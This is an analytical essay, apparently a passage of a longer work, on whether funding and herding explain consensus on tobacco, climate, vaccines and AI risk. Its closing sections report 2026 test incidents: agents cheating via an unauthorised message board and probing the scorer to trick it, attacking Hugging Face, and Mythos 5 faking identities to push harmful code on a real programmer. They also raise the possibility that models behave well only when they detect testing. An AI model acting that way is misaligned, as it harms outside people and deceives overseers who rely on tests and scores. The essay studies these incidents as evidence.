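The Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, the British companies' joint research body, paid Fisher as a consultant. In a 1963 memoir for the Royal Society, his colleagues Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather denied that the fee explained his views. They attributed his interest to a dislike of puritanism and perhaps to the comfort he took in his pipe. They were defending a friend, but their explanation fits the tone of his letters. In any case, the companies had good reason to hire a famous statistician who already doubted the link, which is the kind of selection Holman and Bruner describe. The fee was a reason to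 check his argument closely. Cornfield checked it with a calculation that would have been just as damaging if Fisher had worked for nothing.

### Climate grants

Crichton and Lindzen suspected that climate scientists find what their funders want. A comparison like Cochrane's would be difficult for climate research because governments pay for nearly all of it, but there are still some ways to test their suspicion.

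The theory that carbon dioxide warms the planet predates the grants for climate research. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would raise temperatures, and Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, argued in 1938 that it was already doing so. Neither proved that people caused the warming since 1950.

Agencies award grants before anyone knows the results, and some well-known dissenters have received them. US government grants funded Lindzen's research, and public agencies have supported the satellite record that Christy and Spencer compile. These cases are evidence against the claim that only believers get money, but weaker evidence against a milder bias, because we don't see the doubters whose applications failed. A critic could test for such a bias by comparing applications of similar quality from believers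 and doubters.

Funders with opposite interests provide a better test. In 1972 Mikhail Budyko, a climatologist working for the oil-exporting Soviet state, predicted substantial warming from carbon dioxide. Saudi Arabia has often pressed for weaker wording in the IPCC's summaries, which governments approve line by line, but it accepted the 2021 statement that human influence is unequivocal. In November 2017, under President Trump, US federal agencies published a report naming human activity as the dominant cause of recent warming, although scientists had drafted most of it before he took office. Exxon's scientists and the partly Koch-funded Berkeley Earth project, both described earlier, also reached conclusions that their funders had reason to dislike.

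These cases make it unlikely that money explains the agreement on the cause of the warming. Money could still have a smaller influence on which dangers researchers study, since a proposal about collapsing ice sheets may attract more interest than one about a harmless change in rainfall. The incentives can also change. In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the next national climate assessment. If critics of climate funding are right that scientists reach the conclusions their funders want, American research should increasingly cast doubt on the consensus in the coming years, while European research should not.

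### Who pays for vaccine research

Companies usually pay for the trials that get a vaccine approved, so Cochrane's findings are a reason to read those trials with some suspicion. The trials are also generally too small to detect rare harms. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Within a year, public monitoring had linked it to a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it. If companies controlled vaccine safety research through their funding, that harm would probably have taken much longer to become public.

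The main studies of MMR and autism had other funders. Britain's Medical Research Council supported Smeeth's study, and the US National Institutes of Health supported Jain's. The Danish health ministry and the Novo Nordisk Foundation paid for Hviid's 2019 study. The foundation controls a drug company that makes insulin and other medicines, but not MMR. Public money is not neutral either, because governments that recommend vaccines would be embarrassed to find that the vaccines cause autism. But they also pay much of the cost of caring for autistic people, so they have a reason to find a preventable cause.

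Hviid's employer, the Statens Serum Institut, made and sold vaccines until 2017, some of them containing aluminium. This is a fair reason to examine the 2025 aluminium study especially carefully, and some of the weaknesses described earlier would matter whoever had paid for it. The institute's vaccine business can't explain the British and American findings on MMR, or the results of the monkey study that SafeMinds helped to fund.

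### The dismissed vaccine committee

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. He called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" and said 97 percent of members had left things out of their conflict-of-interest forms.

Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces that figure to a 2009 audit of forms that members of all the CDC's advisory bodies filed in 2007. Medical Economics' *USC study despite his claims vaccine panel conflicts at record lows* traces it to a congressional report from 2000. The audit seems the more likely source, since it examined the forms. Either way, the figure was old, and an incomplete form is not the same as a conflict of interest.

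Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of the committee's members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. On the FDA's vaccine committee, the share reached 27 percent in the early 2000s but has stayed below 4 percent since 2010, according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*. The most common conflict was research funding. Conflicts involving personal income, such as consulting fees or shares, had been below 1 percent on both committees since 2016, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members*.

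Kennedy's case would therefore have been much stronger in 2000. The counts rely on what members declared, so the true figures may be higher, but concealment would have to have increased greatly to explain the whole decline. Even severe conflicts of interest on the committee would not explain the agreement about autism, because the committee makes recommendations and did not run the Danish or British studies.

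Kennedy then chose the new members himself, as Wright did with his five climate critics. Reuters reported that two of Kennedy's choices, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had earned fees as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. By Kennedy's own standard, those financial ties should also have counted against them.

On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that replacing the committee had violated federal procedures. He also temporarily blocked a smaller childhood vaccine schedule that the CDC had introduced in January without the committee's vote. He wrote that only six of the fifteen current members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). The health department said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling.

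In April, Kennedy approved a new charter that directs the committee to look for gaps in safety research and consider ingredients such as aluminium. The charter also gives non-voting seats to groups that say officials hide vaccine risks, according to Goodman's *RFK Jr.’s HHS rewrites rules governing key CDC vaccine committee* (2026). The government appealed against Murphy's ruling in May, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026).

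### Dismissing dissenters by their funding

Defenders of a consensus also often argue that a critic is wrong because of who pays him. Wakefield received more than £400,000 from lawyers who were preparing to sue the makers of MMR, and he did not disclose this in his 1998 paper. The payments were a good reason to investigate, but the paper was discredited because investigators found he had misdescribed how the children came to be in the study, and because much larger studies found no link between the vaccine and autism.

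The case of Peter Lee, a British statistician and consultant to the tobacco industry, shows why the work itself needs checking. In 1986 he and his colleagues pooled the published studies of passive smoking and estimated that it raised non-smokers' risk of lung cancer by about 30 percent. Peto and Doll found this estimate consistent with their own range of 20 to 50 percent, though they criticized other parts of his review (*Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, 1986). A reader who ignored Lee because of his clients would have missed a reasonable estimate. Lee later argued in a book that passive smoking was not a hazard, and Law complained that the book did not mention Lee's consultancy (*Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, 1993).

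Cigarette companies funded a study of Japanese couples that Lee published in 1995. It supported the industry's argument that some wives who called themselves non-smokers really smoked, which would make passive smoking look more dangerous than it is. Eiji Yano, one of the original investigators, still had the data. He reported that Lee had left out results that did not fit and that the full data changed the conclusion. Lee rejected the accusation. Knowing who funded the study does not settle their dispute, because it is about particular records.

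Some journals have refused all tobacco-funded research. When two American lung journals did so in 1995, the *British Medical Journal* called the policy misguided and warned that suppressing some studies would bias reviews of the evidence. The *BMJ* adopted its own ban in 2013. Its 1995 argument is good when outsiders can see the data. But if a funder releases only results it likes, a favorable study would appear whether or not the product was safe, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Readers can give that study little weight without accusing its authors of anything.

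*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a small group of scientists and industry-backed organisations cast doubt on findings about tobacco and climate. Its title has since become a label for dissenters in general. In 2021 Gavin Yamey and David Gorski applied it to the scientists who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, a statement that opposed Covid lockdowns. Yamey and Gorski pointed out that one of these scientists, Sunetra Gupta, had received a grant from a foundation linked to a conservative donor, but they later had to correct some of their own factual claims.

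Some scholars object that writers now use the label too freely. They argue that no industry stood to gain consistently from the Covid dissenters' views, and that the disease was too new for a settled consensus to exist. They also point out that Gupta had presented her arguments before she received the grant. This is good evidence that the money did not buy her opinion, although a donor can still make a view more prominent by funding someone who already holds it. Even if that happened, her critics would still have to show what was wrong with her argument.

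## The herding charges against concern about AI risk

Critics of concern about artificial intelligence (AI) risk also complain about donors. The concern is that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, perhaps because people lose control of it. Claims range from "the chance is too high to ignore" to "we will probably all die". Nobody yet knows which of these are true, so we can't judge the herding charges by how things turned out, as we can with the older ones.

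### Donors' money

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed "propaganda money" from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has come to see rogue AI as a major threat. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations that campaign to regulate AI strictly or halt it. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most.

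Weiss-Blatt made an earlier version of the argument in the Techdirt article *2023*, where she counted half a billion dollars since 2014. She also named the main funders of the groups that issued the two best-known public warnings of 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which published a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, got more than 90 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, got nearly 90 percent from Elon Musk. The Musk figure excludes the institute's largest gift, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million that Buterin donated in 2021.

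Donors have also influenced who works on the problem. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants, which created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. More recently, campaigners have paid for publicity. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million.

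This is good evidence that money has made the concern more prominent. Donors can do that without changing anyone's mind, by supporting people who already agree with them, as in Holman and Bruner's simulations. Open Philanthropy answered that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that "some wealthy people agree that's a serious risk" is not an argument against the risk. He is right, though their agreement doesn't show that the risk is serious.

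Adelstein also said that most people's fears about AI are not the ones the billionaires talk about. Polling supports him. In October 2026, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If the donors had created the public's distrust, extinction should rank higher. Sacks cited as evidence that 83 percent of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, but the two countries differ in many ways besides think tank funding.

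Money does not explain the opinions of AI researchers very well. AI Impacts, a research group, first surveyed them in 2016, before most of the donations. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by its lead researcher Katja Grace, reports that the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. In 2023 it was still 5 percent. A critic might distrust the survey because AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. This fairly answers a charge of dishonesty, but a critic who suspects selection would ask why the money was so easy to find.

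Opponents of AI regulation also have money. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta has also set up committees, and Sacks has since launched one. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1 billion is larger, but it covers more than ten years and includes research as well as campaigning.

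### A small community

Some critics say that people who worry about AI belong to one small network and mostly shared its views before they joined. Many of them read the same forum, LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and the same book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). They work for a few organisations and meet at the same places in Berkeley. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced their ideas to a cluster of older ideologies about perfecting or replacing humanity. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, called AI doomsday scenarios "sci-fi" and said they help AI companies recruit certain types of people, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

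There is some direct evidence that believers select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, taken before the event began, on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. When AI Impacts put a very similar question to AI researchers in 2023, their median answer was 5 percent. The two surveys were more than two years apart and worded slightly differently, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

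Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say, and that safety team members are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

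The second premise of the herding charge is therefore partly true of AI safety researchers. If people join the field only after they have become worried, its members will agree that the risk is serious whether or not it is. The same is true of any field that studies a danger, since people who become earthquake engineers usually already think earthquakes are dangerous. Even so, an outsider can learn little about how large the danger from AI is from the agreement among these researchers.

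Some important members were not convinced at first. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, published a long critique in 2012 of the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. By 2016 he had changed his mind and made AI risk a priority for the foundation. In this case, the largest donor's money followed a change of opinion. But Karnofsky had by then spent years talking to people in the community, so his change of mind was not fully independent of it.

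### Counting one estimate several times

Supporters sometimes treat estimates that depend on one another as separate evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, from less than 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It concludes that catastrophic scenarios deserve serious attention, partly because knowledgeable experts give them so much weight. But it credits the figures partly to Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, and many of the people on the list have debated one another for years. The list also includes two of the movement's donors, Musk and Buterin, and the former head of its largest foundation, Karnofsky.

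*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) gives an example of heavily correlated estimates. It put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models had learned from much of the same text, which probably included reports of AI Impacts' earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little to those surveys. Human experts' answers vary much more, which suggests that the experts are not simply repeating a number they have read.

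AI Impacts' surveys also use nearly the same questions and method each time, so similar results show that opinion is stable, not that it is correct. Fisher made the same objection to the nineteen smoking surveys.

People inside the field have made related complaints. In a 2020 interview, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny, though he still thought the problem deserved more work. If hundreds of people accept an argument that only a few have checked, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those few checks.

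Grace calls the survey answers rough estimates and doesn't claim they are reliable forecasts. She says they are useful because people often assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried. A single survey can refute that assumption. The double-counting charge is a good objection to the way people use the estimates, but it does not show that any one of them is wrong.

### The companies' interest

AI companies may gain from fear of their own products. In late 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies would rather not compete with freely available models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Licensing rules would cost a small firm relatively more than a large one that already has lawyers. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* notes that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic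 had all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said more mildly that sincere worriers might be helping big companies unintentionally. Political committees opposed to strict rules now say that regulation would favor Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors.

The charge was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In May of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license powerful AI, the proposal Ng objected to. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and Brockman was soon funding opponents of regulation. If OpenAI had spread fear to win favorable rules, it seems to have stopped wanting those rules. The concern also predates the AI companies, since Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control.

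The people who make this charge have interests too. LeCun worked at Meta in 2023, when it was giving its models away, and licensing would have threatened that strategy. Ng runs AI businesses.

Herding less easily explains why employees would resign. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

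Resigning is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. The motives of those who stay are harder to judge. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced it. Someone in his job has an incentive to believe that the danger is real and that safety research can reduce it. Kokotajlo has the opposite worry, that many safety advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose solutions that would hurt them.

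### What AI researchers say when asked

The best evidence about the wider field is AI Impacts' fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

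| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% |
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 25% | 26% |
| There should be more, or much more, AI safety research | 72% |
| AI spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 83% |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals deserves substantial or extreme concern | 46% |
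| Most optimistic if AI develops faster over the next five years | 34% |
| Most optimistic if AI develops more slowly over the next five years | 34% |

The mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3 percent, up from 16.2 percent in 2023, and the median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent. The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when the share of respondents who say 10 percent or more rises from 49 to 51 percent.

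Wording made a difference too. AI Impacts randomly gives each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. In 2023 the median was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10 percent for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. In the published report on that survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. Wording affected answers about timing even more. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds by 2098.

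Another group found a larger effect. When researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace answers that this has happened only once, as far as she knows, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5. Her reply is reasonable, but the result suggests some people have no stable number in mind.

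### Who answered the survey

In the latest survey, about 760 researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent, which is under 4 percent of those AI Impacts invited. The result depends on whether the nine-tenths of invitees who gave no answer would have answered similarly. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, which means few people quit because the questions annoyed them.

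In 2023, 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If the same share said so in 2024, and all of them put the risk at 10 percent or more, excluding them would lower the share giving such estimates from 51 to about 45 percent. The median might drop back to 5 percent, but a large minority would still be worried.

Grace's best evidence is that the 2023 respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median of 5 percent. The community can't have recruited many of them, and they had no strong reason to take part. But they are not experts on the subject, and some may have guessed or repeated a figure from the news. Outsiders therefore have to choose between relying on well-informed people who selected themselves and relying on more independent people who know less.

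Some of those invited objected to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, says he declined because many questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. His complaint about those questions is fair, but the extinction question refers only to future AI advances. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them would probably lower the average risk estimate, since many researchers there think talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

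Other surveys ask different questions and give a different impression. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, with a response rate of 4 percent, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This counts against the idea that the whole field is preoccupied with extinction, but it does not contradict AI Impacts' result, because a person can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about something else.

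In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AI systems that improve themselves. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by nine percentage points. The following month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of researchers in a survey, perhaps the same one, favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

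### Forecasters who debated one another

In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and superforecasters, people who have a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The specialists' median estimate was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The specialists may have known more, or people who expect disaster may be more likely to become specialists.

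The institute then brought together a group of people who were worried about AI and a group who were sceptical, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was still about 0.1 percent. Both groups had read each other's arguments closely and hardly changed their estimates, whereas in an information cascade they would have moved towards whichever view was ahead.

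In late spring 2026 the institute asked its current panel of experts and forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article published in Greek on Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best attempt it knows of at such forecasts. It answers "probably not" to whether AI will kill us all, but finds the odds worryingly high. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress in AI than the heads of the leading companies do. If the experts were taking their views from the companies, their forecasts would probably be closer.

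### Dissenters and changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work behind modern AI, but they disagree about its dangers. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. Bengio also became publicly alarmed that year. LeCun called such fears "preposterous". All three had made their reputations long before the donors' money arrived, so neither funding nor a need for acceptance explains their views very well. Bengio has since taken money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy for a research institute, but he had changed his mind two years earlier.

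Some people have also argued for less concern or become less worried. In late 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who both do technical AI safety research, argued that AI would be easy to control and put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 percent. In January 2026 Bengio said that work on a safer design had made him much more optimistic.

Most news about opinion on AI risk since the summer of 2026 has been about people growing more worried, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, had long thought the overall risk was high. But in September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. As with Muller and the climate sceptics, we hear more about people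 who change their minds than about those who don't.

Even people who have worked at the same few companies give very different figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from that month. Besides Hubinger's 10 percent or more within a decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The different conditions and dates explain some of the spread, but people copying one another would probably give closer figures.

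### The climate surveys for comparison

The 97.1 percent agreement on human-caused warming that Dellsén cites comes from John Cook and colleagues' 2013 review of 11,944 abstracts. That figure leaves out the roughly two-thirds of abstracts that took no position on the cause. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues examined a random sample of 3,000 newer papers and found four sceptical of human-caused warming. By comparison, AI researchers are almost evenly divided on whether the chance of human extinction or disempowerment from AI is at least 10 percent.

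This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI researchers, because the climate papers concern the cause of something that is already happening. Climate scientists also disagree when they predict future warming. In 2024 *The Guardian* asked several hundred senior IPCC authors how much warming they expected this century. About three-quarters expected at least 2.5°C, almost half expected at least 3°C, and 6 percent expected it to stay within 1.5°C. But hardly any climate scientist would say there is no problem, whereas LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI poses any real danger of extinction.

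There is fairly broad agreement on weaker claims, such as that AI safety deserves more research, and a critic could reasonably ask whether copying, pressure or money produced that agreement. But outside the safety community there is no consensus that catastrophe is likely, or even that its chance is above 10 percent, so critics are wrong to blame herding for one and supporters are wrong to cite the surveys as proof of one.

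## Evidence about AI risk compared with the older cases

Someone can think AI safety deserves more research and still reject every published estimate of the chance of extinction. AI risk concern combines several claims, and they need different evidence:

1. Current AI systems sometimes act against their instructions.
2. AI capabilities are growing fast.
3. There is a serious possibility that people will lose control of future systems.
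4. A particular probability of human extinction, such as 10 percent, is right.

The first two claims are about things people can already observe. The other two are about the future, where most of the disagreement lies. Evidence for one claim may provide little support for another, just as thermometers could show that the planet was warming but not why.

### What AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task largely by itself, for example by writing and running programs. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents were working on hacking exercises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised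 message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting harmful code, but the programmer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

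Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. But the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Whether the agents disobeyed instructions depends on the case. In the LessWrong discussion of the METR investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers pointed out that OpenAI's exercises told agents they would fail if they took an unintended route. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because the need for such an instruction had not been clear. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably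 after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

Both tests may share a flaw because they involved hacking, and a model that is trying to break into one system may be readier to break into another. The tasks were also very hard. The LessWrong readers cited an estimate that agents could not break into 30 to 40 percent of OpenAI's target programs in the intended way, and impossible tasks tend to encourage cheating. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

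*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise for AISI to test whether the agents had simply thought that the people they targeted were part of a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

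The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated but never made the opposite error. Lindzen accused climate scientists of looking only for errors that suited them, and that description fits this model fairly well.

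The people who investigated OpenAI took no payment from the company, according to their statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three of them worked at its offices for a total of six days, and one, Ajeya Cotra, had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to AI safety. A critic might distrust them for these ties, but OpenAI supplied the records and could have objected to an exaggeration.

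Readers on LessWrong had the opposite worry, because OpenAI had limited which dates and questions the investigators could examine. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, and to get through the records in time, they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, which had played a small part in the attack. These are good criticisms, but such restrictions are more likely to have made the investigators miss misconduct than report misconduct that didn't happen.

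### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

The incidents are strong evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the third. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, given the agents open access to the internet, and had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise as it ran. It warned that it had seen only a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Concluding that people will lose control of much more capable systems requires extrapolating a long way, as researchers did from tar on the backs of mice to the lungs of smokers.

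Suppose the chance of seeing this sort of misbehaviour by now is 95 percent if people will eventually lose control of AI, and 60 percent if they won't. The second figure might be that high because engineers find and fix early faults in most technologies. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Someone who had put the chance of losing control at 20 percent should raise it to 28 percent, and someone who had put it at 0.12 percent should raise it to 0.19 percent. A sceptic who had been sure that a controllable technology would never misbehave this way should change his mind much more.

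Doll and Hill showed that lung cancer became more common the more people smoked. The equivalent for AI would be more misbehaviour in more capable models, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5 reasoned towards convenient conclusions more often than less capable Anthropic models. Anthropic also restarted several models from one point in the record of the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

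Anthropic says that biased reasoning has decreased across its production models over time, and suspects that changes in training are responsible. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they are more aware of being tested. If they behave well only when they recognise a test, their good results tell us little about how they behave otherwise.

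### Companies that report their own failures

When a cigarette company's chemist told his managers that smoking causes cancer, his statement was strong evidence because they wanted the opposite answer. AI companies have more mixed interests when they report their models' failures. An agent that attacks another firm may frighten customers and lead to regulation, but it also shows how capable the product is. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures to "dueling banjos" and links to a piece on whether one of them was "real worry or marketing".

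Marketing explains some of the details poorly. OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which is embarrassing and unlikely to attract customers. A company that wanted to show off would describe its agents' skill and leave out its own carelessness. AISI's interests are also mixed, because dangerous AI gives it a reason to exist, but it had to admit that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as the models improved.

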